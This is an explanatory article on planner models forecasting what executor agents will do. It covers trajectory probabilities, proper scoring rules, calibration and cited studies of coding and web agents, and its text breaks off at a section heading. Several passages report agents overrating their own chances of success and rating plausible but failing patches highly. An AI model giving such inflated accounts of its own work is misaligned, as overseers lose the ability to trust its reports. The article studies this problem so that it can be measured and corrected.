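# Planner models that predict what their executor models will do

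## Planners, executors and the forecasts between them

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through software tools. The model produces only text, and a surrounding program, called the harness, runs any tool call in that text (a web search, a file edit, a shell command) and returns the result as new text for the model to read. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) defines a coding agent as this pair, a model inside a harness. The loop repeats until the model stops or reaches a step limit. The full record of one run, including each action and the observation that came back, is its trajectory. A trajectory can be misleading about the result. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

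Many agent systems divide work between a planner, the model that decides what to do, and an executor, which takes the actions. The executor may be another model or a later call to the same model. The planner has to rely on expectations about which steps the executor will take, whether it will succeed, and what its actions will lead to. A forecast is a statement of such an expectation, made before the event and with a probability where possible.

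Suppose a software team automates its bug queue. A planner reads each bug report, writes a short plan and sends both to a coding executor, which can read files, edit them and run tests. The harness stops the executor after 40 steps. One report concerns a calendar program that crashes on 29 February. The planner tells the executor to find the function that parses dates, correct it, add a test for leap years and run the whole test suite. It also forecasts an 80% chance that the executor will fix the bug. The team counts the bug as fixed if its own test for the crash, which currently fails, passes afterwards and nothing that worked before has broken. (SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, applies the same rule, as Anthropic describes it.) The planner sends the report to the executor when the forecast is 80%, but if it were 30%, the planner might send the report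 to a more expensive model or to a person instead.

### Three arrangements

The bug queue is an example of the most familiar arrangement, in which a planner directs a separate executor. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) built a simple version for web browsing. The planner sees the user's goal and a screenshot of the first page once, then writes a plan. At every step, the executor receives that plan and the current page and chooses low-level actions, up to 30 in total. This plan is static, unlike a dynamic plan, which changes during the run, either when the executor has trouble or after every step.

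Planning and execution seem to be somewhat separate skills. Zambrano and colleagues collected 158 web tasks that agents without a planner had failed in all 25 attempts. With plans written as ordinary lists of subgoals, GPT-4.1-mini planning for Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 10.7% of them at least once in five runs. Gemini planning for itself solved 5.7%, and GPT-4.1-mini planning for itself solved 5.1%. These are small models by late-2026 standards and the percentages are based on a handful of tasks, but the results are a reason not to judge an executor by the quality of its planner.

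Commercial products use the same split. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting that plans with the Opus model and executes with the Sonnet model, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes systems at the code-editor company Cursor in which planners create tasks and hundreds of workers carry them out. One such system ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) instead trains a single model to act as planner or worker depending on its system prompt.

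In another arrangement, an agent consults a world model before it acts. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a text world model as one that takes the current state and a candidate action and predicts the next state as text. The prediction might be a web page, a terminal's output or a user's reply. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives an example similar to the bug queue, in which an agent is about to run a Python script and the world model must predict from the array sizes that the script will run out of memory, and which error message will appear. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), the planner tries out tool calls on the world model before any real call, and uses the simulated results to revise the plan until it looks workable. These forecasts are about the environment, and the same model may both decide and act.

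The remaining arrangement is self-prediction, in which a model forecasts its own behaviour in a situation it is not yet in. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) does this with ethical dilemmas. The prompt tells the model that it will soon reason through a dilemma step by step but should not start yet, and asks for the probabilities that its "future self" will give at the end. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) shows a model the exact test item and asks it to predict its own outcome. In the bug queue, the team could ask the coding executor how likely it is to fix a bug before letting it open any files. The forecast could still be wrong, because the executor has not yet read the code, seen the failing test or made its first mistake, all of which will shape what it does.

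### The forecast inside a plan

Even a plan that contains only instructions depends on predictions about what will happen when the executor follows it, and leaving those predictions unwritten makes them harder to check. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) prompts its planner for a numbered list of steps so complete that the executor needs "ZERO judgment calls", and doesn't ask for probabilities. But in such a list, "Correct the function", for example, is a sensible step only if the executor will have found the function, and "Run the whole test suite" is sensible only if the suite will start. A planner may issue a plan it expects to fail if nothing better is available, but to choose that plan it still has to compare the probable results of the alternatives.

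The forecast has two parts, which a standard formula separates. Write $a_t$ for the executor's action at step $t$, $o_t$ for the observation that comes back, and $h_t$ for everything that came before: the prompt, the plan, and all earlier actions and observations. The probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ steps is then

$$P(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; E(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

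The factor $\pi$ is the probability that the executor chooses this action, given what it has seen. The factor $E$ is the probability that the environment responds this way. *TreeHCA* (2026) and *BACAM* (2026), two works on training agents, write the formula in essentially this form. *Who Deserves the Reward?* uses a simpler formula in which the tool's response depends only on the latest action. That is too simple for a bug queue, where the response also depends on what happened earlier, so $E$ has to include the history. For example, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* that deleting a file may print nothing, but trying to read it many steps later should return an error.

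The probability that a run goes exactly as planned falls quickly as the plan gets longer. If a plan has ten steps and the planner puts both factors at 0.98 for every step, that probability is $0.98^{20}$, about 67%. The chance of a fix can be higher, because many different trajectories end with the bug gone, and the probability of success is the sum of their probabilities. *TreeHCA* writes this sum as the value of the history so far, meaning the probability of a successful end given everything up to that point. The planner's 80% estimates that value before the first step, so it is compatible with a low probability that the executor follows the plan exactly.

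A planner can be wrong about either factor, the executor's action or the environment's response. It may expect the executor to add a leap-year test, but the executor makes the edit and stops. Such departures are common. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, gave plans to a general-purpose executor and found that on three of four benchmarks it carried out the planned steps in order in fewer than half of its runs. In other cases the executor runs the test suite as predicted, but the suite does not start because a library is missing. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports many errors of this second type. On problems that needed between 2 and 30 actions, the four models it tested failed to reach the goal in most cases. The most frequent failure was an action whose preconditions did not hold,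 which means the planner had in effect assigned a high probability to a response that the environment could not give.

Oota and colleagues note that a run may fail because the executor followed a poor plan or because it abandoned a good one. Someone has to read the trajectory to tell which happened, because the final result does not show it.

### What changes when the executor is a language model

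Automated planning is decades older than language models, and a classical planner has little need to predict what its executor will do. It works from a list of actions, each with preconditions that must hold beforehand, effects that hold afterwards, and a fixed implementation in code. If the plan contains "move the crate to bay 4", one known routine moves the crate.

Daneshi, Patra and colleagues examine what happens when every action is instead a call to a language-model agent in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*. They acknowledge that robotics and space exploration have long dealt with failed actions, monitoring and replanning. The difference with language-model agents is that the smaller steps within an action aren't fixed in advance. The agent chooses them during the run, often only after a tool has returned something, and listing every sequence it might choose would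 make the planner's model unmanageably large.

The executor may also have information that the planner lacks, such as the trip budget or hotel check-in time in the travel-booking case that Daneshi and colleagues study. In the bug queue, the planner has seen only the report. The executor opens the date-parsing file and reads in a comment at the top that a script generates the file and nobody should edit it by hand. It ignores step two of the plan and edits the script, which fixes the bug even though the planner's forecast of its actions was wrong.

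This is why Daneshi and colleagues separate two sources of unpredictability. One is noise and error, which a careful planner has to guard against. The other is the agent's freedom to choose how to do the job, which planning researchers call angelic non-determinism because the choice can work in the plan's favour. Daneshi and colleagues argue that existing planners for non-deterministic actions cannot represent this freedom directly.

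The noise is large enough to matter for any single forecast. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, repeating each task ten times under identical settings. One agent, built on the open-weight model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try. Over five tries, it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time. If every task had carried the same 34.4% chance of success, the agent would have solved about 88% at least once and about 0.5% every time. If luck had played no part, all three figures would have been 34.4%. The actual results fall between these two cases, so they reflect both luck and large differences in difficulty between tasks. A planner may be able to learn the differences in difficulty. But on roughly 37% of tasks, a set of five tries would contain both successes and failures,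 and no forecast made from the task alone can be both confident and reliable for those tasks.

Reducing the randomness in the model's word choice does not remove the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues set the temperature, which controls that randomness, to zero and still saw runs differ, often within the first few percent of the text. A stronger model in the same experiment was steadier, with mixed results on about 27% of tasks. The problem may fade as models improve, but it was still present in September 2026, when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had six pairings of agent and model improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each pairing 52 times. The typical spread between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages.

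The harness is also part of the executor. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an experiment by Lewis in which changing only how the harness handled a tight context window raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72, with the same model on the same 169 tasks. A forecast that specifies only the model is therefore incomplete, because the same model with another prompt, other tools or another step limit has a different $\pi$.

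### Hidden, shown and enforced forecasts

When the executor is a language model, it can also read the planner's forecast about it. How much the forecast's accuracy matters therefore depends partly on what happens to the forecast after the planner makes it.

If the planner writes its 80% forecast to a log that the executor never sees, the forecast is hidden. It adds nothing to the executor's history $h_t$, so recording it doesn't change the executor's choices. But a hidden forecast can still affect the run if the planner acts on it, for example by cutting the step limit from 40 to 15.

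A shown forecast is one that the executor reads. Its text becomes part of $h_t$, so every later choice depends on it to some degree. An executor told that it has an 80% chance of success might persist longer or check its work less. The planner therefore needs a forecast that is still accurate after the executor has read it (a fixed point), which may differ from the forecast that would be accurate if the executor never saw it.

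When a forecast is enforced, code makes the executor carry it out. Oota and colleagues directly compare enforcing a plan with showing it to the executor. In one condition the executor receives the plan as text and can depart from it. In another, a router written in ordinary code sends the task to an executor whose control flow has the plan's structure built in. Enforcement can also be partial. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026) describes a program that runs a plan's coded steps one after another and returns to the model only when it needs a missing value or reaches a step written in plain language. For the coded steps the executor factor is 1, and a planner deserves no credit for predicting them. The environment factor is unchanged, because code can guarantee that the test suite runs but not that the tests pass.

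A forecast also differs from an instruction, even when the wording is nearly the same. "Run the whole test suite before you finish" is an instruction that the executor can obey or ignore, while "The executor will run the whole test suite before it finishes, 90%" is a forecast that will turn out true or false. An executor that reads the forecast may well treat it as an instruction. In the bug queue, the planner shows the executor the four-step plan but keeps the 80% forecast in the log. That forecast assumes the executor is working from this plan, so the planner would need to revise it if it changed a step.

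## Writing and scoring a forecast that can be checked

A forecast counts as evidence only if two people who read the same trajectory would agree on whether it came true. "It will handle the tests" doesn't meet that standard. Suppose the executor in the bug queue adds a leap-year test, runs that one test, sees it pass and stops. The forecast was right if "handle" means writing a test, but wrong if it means running the whole suite. A checkable version would be "Within its 40 steps, the executor will run the whole test suite at least once after its last edit to a source file, 90%." A short script can check that against the trajectory, and in this example the forecast did not come true.

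### What to fix before the run

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes an evaluation result as a function of the task, the agent, the environment and the scorer. Any of these can change while the wording of the forecast stays the same, so the team has to record all four, along with the predicted event, the information used to make the forecast and the deadline.

The event need not be success. For the 29 February bug, the planner could forecast any of these:

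| Event | Forecast | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The executor fixes the bug, 80% | The team's crash test passes and nothing else breaks |
| Next action | Its first tool call searches for the date parser, 70% | The first call in the trajectory |
| Order of steps | It edits the parser before it adds a test, 85% | The positions of the two edits |
| Resulting state | The test suite starts the first time it runs, 90% | The terminal output |
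| Cost | It uses under 1 million tokens, 75% | The provider's usage record |

The quantity that a forecast of resource consumption predicts depends on when the forecast is made. *TokenCast* (2026) distinguishes a task's total consumption, forecast before the agent starts, from its remaining consumption, which the forecaster re-estimates as the run proceeds.

The record should give the exact versions of the executor's model and harness, along with its prompt, tools, temperature and step limit. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in one harness and 34.9% in another. In a single harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero.

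Forecasters with different information answer different questions. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected success forecasts before, during and after coding runs. Before the run, the forecaster could read the task and the repository but couldn't execute anything. During the run it saw the trajectory so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, writes the target as $P(Y=1 \mid h_t)$, where $Y$ is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and $h_t$ is the history at step $t$. When the planner makes its 80% forecast, $h_t$ contains little more than the bug report and the plan.

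The planner must submit the forecast before the executor's first step, and the event must happen before the step limit. The team also needs a rule for cases such as a server crash halfway through a run or a planner that gives no number. Hathidara replaces a missing or unreadable forecast with 0.5. Such defaults can make up most of the data. In one of Hathidara's tests, the untrained model wrote a readable forecast in only 8% of samples.

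Finally, the rule that decides the result has to be right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Agents looked better calibrated on those 26 tasks than on the full set. This makes sense, because an agent that confidently solves a task will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

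### Four measures

Write $c_i$ for the forecast probability of success in run $i$, and $y_i$ for the result, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Over $N$ runs, the Brier score and the logarithmic score are

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2 \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\ln c_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\big]$$

Lower scores are better for both. Suppose the planner forecasts a 0.8 chance of success for each of ten bugs and the executor fixes five. Each success adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and each failure adds $0.8^2 = 0.64$, so the Brier score, which is the average, is 0.34. Forecasting 0.5 for every bug would have scored 0.25. Ten runs is a small sample, but if the chance of success had really been 80% for every bug, the executor would fix five or fewer only about 3% of the time.

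Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares forecasts with frequencies. The team sorts the forecasts into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of runs in each bin. AUROC measures discrimination. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. (The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives ties no credit, so copying it literally would give a constant forecast an AUROC of 0.)

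| Measure | Question it answers | Always 0.8 | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | How far were the probabilities from the results? | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic score | How much probability went to what actually happened? | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| ECE | Do runs with an 80% forecast succeed 80% of the time? | 0.30 | 0 |
| AUROC | Do successes get higher forecasts than failures? | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Always forecasting 0.5 gives a perfect ECE here but doesn't help the team choose which bugs to send to the executor. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) notes more generally that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative if it always predicts the overall frequency. ECE also depends on the bins. Lane (2025) notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a tiny change in one forecast can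 move it into the next bin and make ECE jump.

The Brier and logarithmic scores don't have this weakness, because both are strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a penalty $S$ as proper if, for a forecaster who believes $Q$, no other forecast $P$ has a lower expected penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}\,S(Q,Y) \le \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}\,S(P,Y)$$

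It is strictly proper if every $P$ other than $Q$ does worse. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true chance of success is $p$ and the forecast is $c$, the expected score is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $c=p$. The absolute error $|c-y|$ looks just as reasonable but isn't proper. With a true chance of 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected error of 0.30. A team that selects planners by absolute error will therefore favour exaggeration. (Propriety also assumes that the forecast doesn't change the outcome, which can fail once the executor reads it.)

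Hathidara trained a shopping agent's forecasts with six rewards, some proper and some not, including one based on absolute error. All six gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, with no statistically clear differences. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, and exaggerated forecasts can keep the right order, so this result doesn't show that absolute error is a safe reward.

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules may rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the team should choose its rule before seeing results. The logarithmic score is infinite if the forecaster gave zero probability to what happened, and Lane warns that a few wrong labels can then dominate the average. The Brier score is therefore safer for a bug queue, where a faulty test will sometimes reject a good fix. For a full forecast of token use, which gives a probability for every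 possible number of tokens, the equivalent of the Brier score is the continuous ranked probability score. It applies the Brier score to "the executor will use at most $x$ tokens" and integrates over all $x$.

### Repairing calibration by subtraction

In a slightly more varied example, the planner forecasts 0.9 for five bugs, of which the executor fixes three, and 0.7 for another five, of which it fixes two. Both forecasts are 0.3 too high. Subtracting 0.3 from each gives 0.6 and 0.4, which match the success rates. ECE falls from 0.30 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.24. AUROC stays at 0.60 because subtracting the same number from every forecast can't change their order.

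Lane describes a standard way of splitting the score that separates the two effects:

$$B = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between each forecast value and the success rate at that value, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared distance of those success rates from the overall rate, and uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the overall rate. The original forecasts give $0.09 - 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.33$. Subtracting 0.3 removed the 0.09 but left the resolution at 0.01. In practice the team would have to estimate the 0.3 from earlier runs, since a correction fitted to these ten results will always look good on them.

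The same thing happened when Kaddour and colleagues asked GPT-5.2-Codex to judge finished patches, using either an ordinary review prompt or one that told it to look for bugs. The bug-hunting prompt reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, but it lowered the forecasts almost as much on good patches (0.11) as on bad ones (0.12), and AUROC didn't improve. Platt scaling, which passes the old forecasts through a fitted two-parameter curve, reduced ECE to 0.01 without a new prompt. The original forecasts had an AUROC of only 0.58, so the corrected ones were probably all close to the 35% base rate. With two other models, the bug-hunting prompt lowered the forecasts more on bad patches, which recalibration could not have done, but the samples were too small to be sure of the difference.

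### Repeated runs and the noise limit

The term $p(1-p)$ in the expected Brier score doesn't depend on the forecast, so no forecaster with the same information can score below it on average. It is 0.25 for a bug that the executor fixes half the time, and about 0.02 for one it fixes 98% of the time.

This makes a single run of each bug hard to interpret. If the executor fixes five bugs out of ten, it might always fix those five and never fix the others, in which case a perfect forecaster would score 0. Or it might have a 50% chance of fixing each of the ten, in which case a perfect forecaster would score 0.25. Running the executor twice on each bug under identical settings helps distinguish these cases. If the executor fixes a bug with probability $p$, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so half the share of bugs with disagreeing runs estimates the noise limit.

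AUROC also has a limit, because even perfect forecasts can score low on it. If the true chances in the last example were 0.6 and 0.4, the corrected planner would be perfect, but its AUROC would average only 0.60. For this reason, *Strangers to Themselves* estimates a "noise ceiling" for each behaviour it studies, which is the correlation a perfect predictor would reach given the measurement noise. It reports results as a share of that ceiling and drops behaviours that are too noisy to rank.

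How accurate a forecast can be depends on the event being forecast as well as the task. When Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied much more in the order. The maximum accuracy is therefore lower for a forecast of the order of steps than for a forecast of which kinds of step will occur. Token use also varies between runs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each task. The most expensive run used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest on average, and up to 30 times as many in extreme cases.

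The number of repeats depends on their purpose. If a bug has a 50% chance of being fixed, the standard error of the estimated chance is 22 percentage points after five runs and 16 after ten. That is only precise enough to cast doubt on an 80% forecast for that bug. To estimate the planner's average Brier score, the team usually learns more from new bugs than from more runs of old ones, but it needs many new bugs. With 100 tasks, one AUROC of 0.62 in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment had a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75. Forecasts at successive steps of one run don't add much to the sample, because they all share one outcome. For this reason, Hathidara resamples whole tasks when computing intervals in the live experiments.

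### What a forecast has to beat

A Brier score means little without the base rate. As *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes, a forecaster that always states the overall success rate $q$ scores $q(1-q)$. That is 0.25 when half the runs succeed and 0.09 when 90% do, so a score of 0.10 would be excellent in the first case but slightly worse than always stating the base rate in the second. A common way to adjust for this is the skill score, $1 - B/B_{\text{base}}$, where $B_{\text{base}}$ is the score from always stating the base rate. The planner that always said 0.8 has a skill of −0.36, and the recalibrated one has 0.04. The base rate must come from earlier runs of the same executor, because nobody knew in advance that the executor would fix exactly half.

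A simple statistical predictor is a harder opponent. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted a method from school testing that gives each agent an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\beta$, and predicts

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

If an agent's ability is 1.4 above a task's difficulty, its predicted chance of success is 80%. Ability is estimated from the agent's past results. For a new task, a linear regression estimates the difficulty from features such as a language model's ratings of how much specialist knowledge the task needs. On SWE-bench Verified, this method reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for a baseline that uses each agent's average success rate as the forecast for every task. Both figures pool many agents, so they partly reflect how well the forecasts separate strong agents from weak ones. With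 a single executor, the baseline gives every task the same forecast, so its AUROC is 0.5.

The predictor also used the reference solution and the tests, which a planner wouldn't have. It reached 0.79 using only language-model ratings of the problem statement, and that version is a fairer comparison for the bug queue's planner. The predictor also needs past results from similar work. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, Ge and colleagues got 0.76 after training on other tasks from the same benchmark, but 0.67 after training only on three different benchmarks.

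For forecasts made during a run, even cruder predictors can do well. Hathidara trained agents to state their confidence at every step in three text environments, and their AUROC rose to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. A predictor that used only the step number and output length beat the trained agents in two of the three, scoring 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. Hathidara therefore also computes AUROC within each task, comparing successful attempts only with failed attempts at the same task. A planner's forecast from before the run can't do well on that measure, because it gives every attempt at a task the same number. For forecasts of behaviour, the average behaviour of other models is another useful baseline.

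### Keeping the record

The harness should write the log and store it where neither the planner nor the executor can edit it. Before the first step, it records the forecast, when the forecast was made, the planner's model and prompt, everything the planner had read, the executor's full settings, the code that will decide the result, and whether the forecast is hidden, shown or enforced. It then computes a cryptographic hash of this entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a character, and sends it to a separate system. The executor starts only after that system confirms receipt. If the planner revises its forecast, the harness adds a new entry and keeps the old one. After the run, it adds the trajectory, the cost and the result.

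The log must also include forecasts for bugs that the executor never received. If the planner sends every bug with a forecast below 30% to a person, the team won't learn whether those forecasts were right unless it gives the executor a random sample of those bugs anyway.

Changing the analysis can mislead as much as changing a forecast. With four measures, several baselines and a choice of which runs to include, someone can nearly always find a comparison that the planner wins. *Strangers to Themselves* guards against this by tuning its methods on one part of the data, writing down its claims, and then evaluating once on a held-out part. Hathidara fixed the main measure and the success criterion in advance, and reported that none of the trained agents met that criterion.

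## Forecasting whether the executor will succeed

The 80% forecast for the leap-year bug is useful only if a different number would lead to a different action. The planner can send the bug to the executor, choose a stronger and more expensive executor, ask a person, or leave the bug alone.

Suppose an executor run costs $5 and a person can fix any bug for $100. If the team's test catches every failed fix and a person then takes over, sending a bug to the executor costs $5 plus $100 times the chance of failure. That is cheaper than going straight to a person whenever the chance of success is above 5%. If bad fixes reach customers first, and cleaning up costs another $150, each failure costs $250 and the break-even chance of success rises to 62%. With an 80% forecast, the expected cost is $55, so the team would use the executor. But if only half the bugs with that forecast get fixed, the expected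 cost is $130, and the team should have sent them to a person.

Calibration matters in this example because the team compares the forecast with a fixed threshold. If the executor had time for only twenty bugs a night and the team chose the most promising ones, only the order of the forecasts would matter. Similar choices come up during the run, when the harness can stop it, and afterwards, when the team can accept the patch or pay someone to review it.

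### From P(IK) to P(IS)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict P(IK), or P("I know"), the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly. They had each model answer every trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, for example, they put the question in the training data 20 times labeled "know" and 10 times labeled "don't know". They then trained an extra output on the model to predict the label from the question alone.

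The largest model, trained on trivia, made well-calibrated forecasts on new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.86. On arithmetic its AUROC was 0.93, but its Brier score was 0.19, which fell to 0.04 once the training data included arithmetic and other tasks. On a story-completion test, the trivia-trained model's forecasts were uniformly low, and its Brier score of 0.43 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%. So calibration on one kind of task is poor evidence of calibration on another, even when the forecasts still rank questions well.

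P(IK) also depends on what is in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised the prediction to 78%.

Kaddour and colleagues extended the idea to agents as P(IS), for "I succeed":

$$P(\text{IS}) = P(\text{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I})$$

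Here $M$ is the underlying model, $t$ is the task, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the information available when the forecaster gives its estimate. Unlike a trivia answer, which depends only on the model, P(IS) also depends on how the environment responds over many steps. The forecaster can be a separate agent with its own prompt, as long as it runs on the same model as the executor. This includes a planner that plans for another copy of itself, but not one that plans for a different model.

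### Before, during and after a coding run

Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes about 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks and then forecast the success of its own runs. The table gives the average forecast and the AUROC, with 95% intervals where the paper reports them.

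| Model (actual success) | Before the run | After, ordinary review | After, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 70%; 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 73%; 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 61%; 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 99%; 0.53 | 77%; 0.51 | 62%; 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 64%; 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 61%; 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 47%; 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Every average forecast is far too high. In all nine cases, the forecasts also had a worse Brier score than predicting the model's actual success rate for every task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the best of the three scores was 0.31, while always predicting a 35% chance of success would have scored 0.23.

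For all three models, forecasts made before the run had a higher AUROC than those made after an ordinary review, even though the reviewer had the finished patch. The intervals are wide, so the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. One task was to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The forecast before the run was 45%, because the executor would need to know the exact name of a Chromium option. After the reviewer saw a tidy patch, the forecast was 82%, but the patch failed.

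Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. Before the run, all three models' estimates fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Asking a different model to assess the work may not produce lower estimates either. In a small test with 25 patches, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 72% for its own and 91% for GPT-5.2-Codex's.

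Forecasts made during the run fell as it went on, but they fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, the average forecast dropped from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. Claude's forecasts fell slightly more in the successful runs (46 points, against 38 in the failed ones), and by the last checkpoint they were too low on average. A harness that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped runs that were going to succeed as well as runs that were going to fail. Only Gemini's AUROC improved during the run, from 0.49 to 0.64.

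For GPT-5.2-Codex, Platt scaling improved calibration more than the bug-hunting prompt did, and the prompt raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch. For Claude and Gemini, the prompt may also have improved the ranking of patches, though the sample is too small to be sure. A patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, shows how the prompt could improve ranking. The patch added a missing identifier to a list of fields, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later function would still drop the field and gave it 25%, and the patch did fail. Platt scaling could not have found this fault, because it is fitted only to past forecasts and their outcomes.

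### Acting on the estimate

A poor forecast does little damage if the model ignores it when deciding what to do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by offering models a series of nine contracts, each for one Python task. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. Before each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined, and the results of earlier contracts stayed in its prompt. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect forecasts would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

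The models' decisions were roughly consistent with their forecasts. Each tended to accept a contract when its forecast was above some threshold and decline it otherwise, with some aversion to risk. The decisions were still poor because the forecasts were too high. Even after eight contracts, every model predicted success more than half the time.

Some models nevertheless learned to act more cautiously. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of those it was offered, and its profits rose, although it had hardly improved at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 received the same kind of feedback but kept accepting too many contracts. Putting a record of past runs in a planner's prompt might therefore make it more selective, but the effect is worth testing on the specific model a team uses.

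In another experiment, ten models worked on SWE-bench Verified and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first call, and models with extended reasoning were no better than the others. These forecasts rose during the run, while those collected by Kaddour and colleagues fell. This may be because Barkan and colleagues asked the executor about its own work, while Kaddour and colleagues gave the partial trajectory to a separate agent and told it to look for signs of confusion. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly suggests that forecasts are high because an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it.

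### When a late forecast is worth more

Forecasts made at the end of a run are sometimes stronger than the ones in the table. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models state their confidence at every step as they searched the web to answer difficult research questions. The AUROC of that confidence averaged no more than 0.60 halfway through a run, but rose to 0.85 at the final step. The forecasts were still badly calibrated, averaging 77% halfway and 65% at the end, while only 31% of runs succeeded.

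Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the executor often abandons one line of search for another. On the BrowseComp benchmark, it did so at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. Confidence halfway through a run therefore often relates to a search that the executor is about to give up. Confidence became steadily more informative after the executor's last change of direction.

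On command-line tasks, where an early action can change files that later actions depend on, executors changed direction less often. AUROC for the three models tested was 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through these tasks and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. The reviewers in the SWE-bench Pro experiment did much worse, perhaps partly because they could read the whole patched repository but couldn't run any of it, while these executors could run commands and see the results.

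For research tasks, this affects when the harness should intervene. If it had flagged every run with confidence below 90% at the halfway point, 64% of the flagged runs would have failed, barely more than the 62% failure rate across all runs. Applying the same rule at the end would have caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs would have failed. Li and colleagues found that letting the executor finish, then restarting if its final confidence was low, gave more correct answers than interrupting it to reconsider, for a similar number of steps.

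### Training confidence against the outcome

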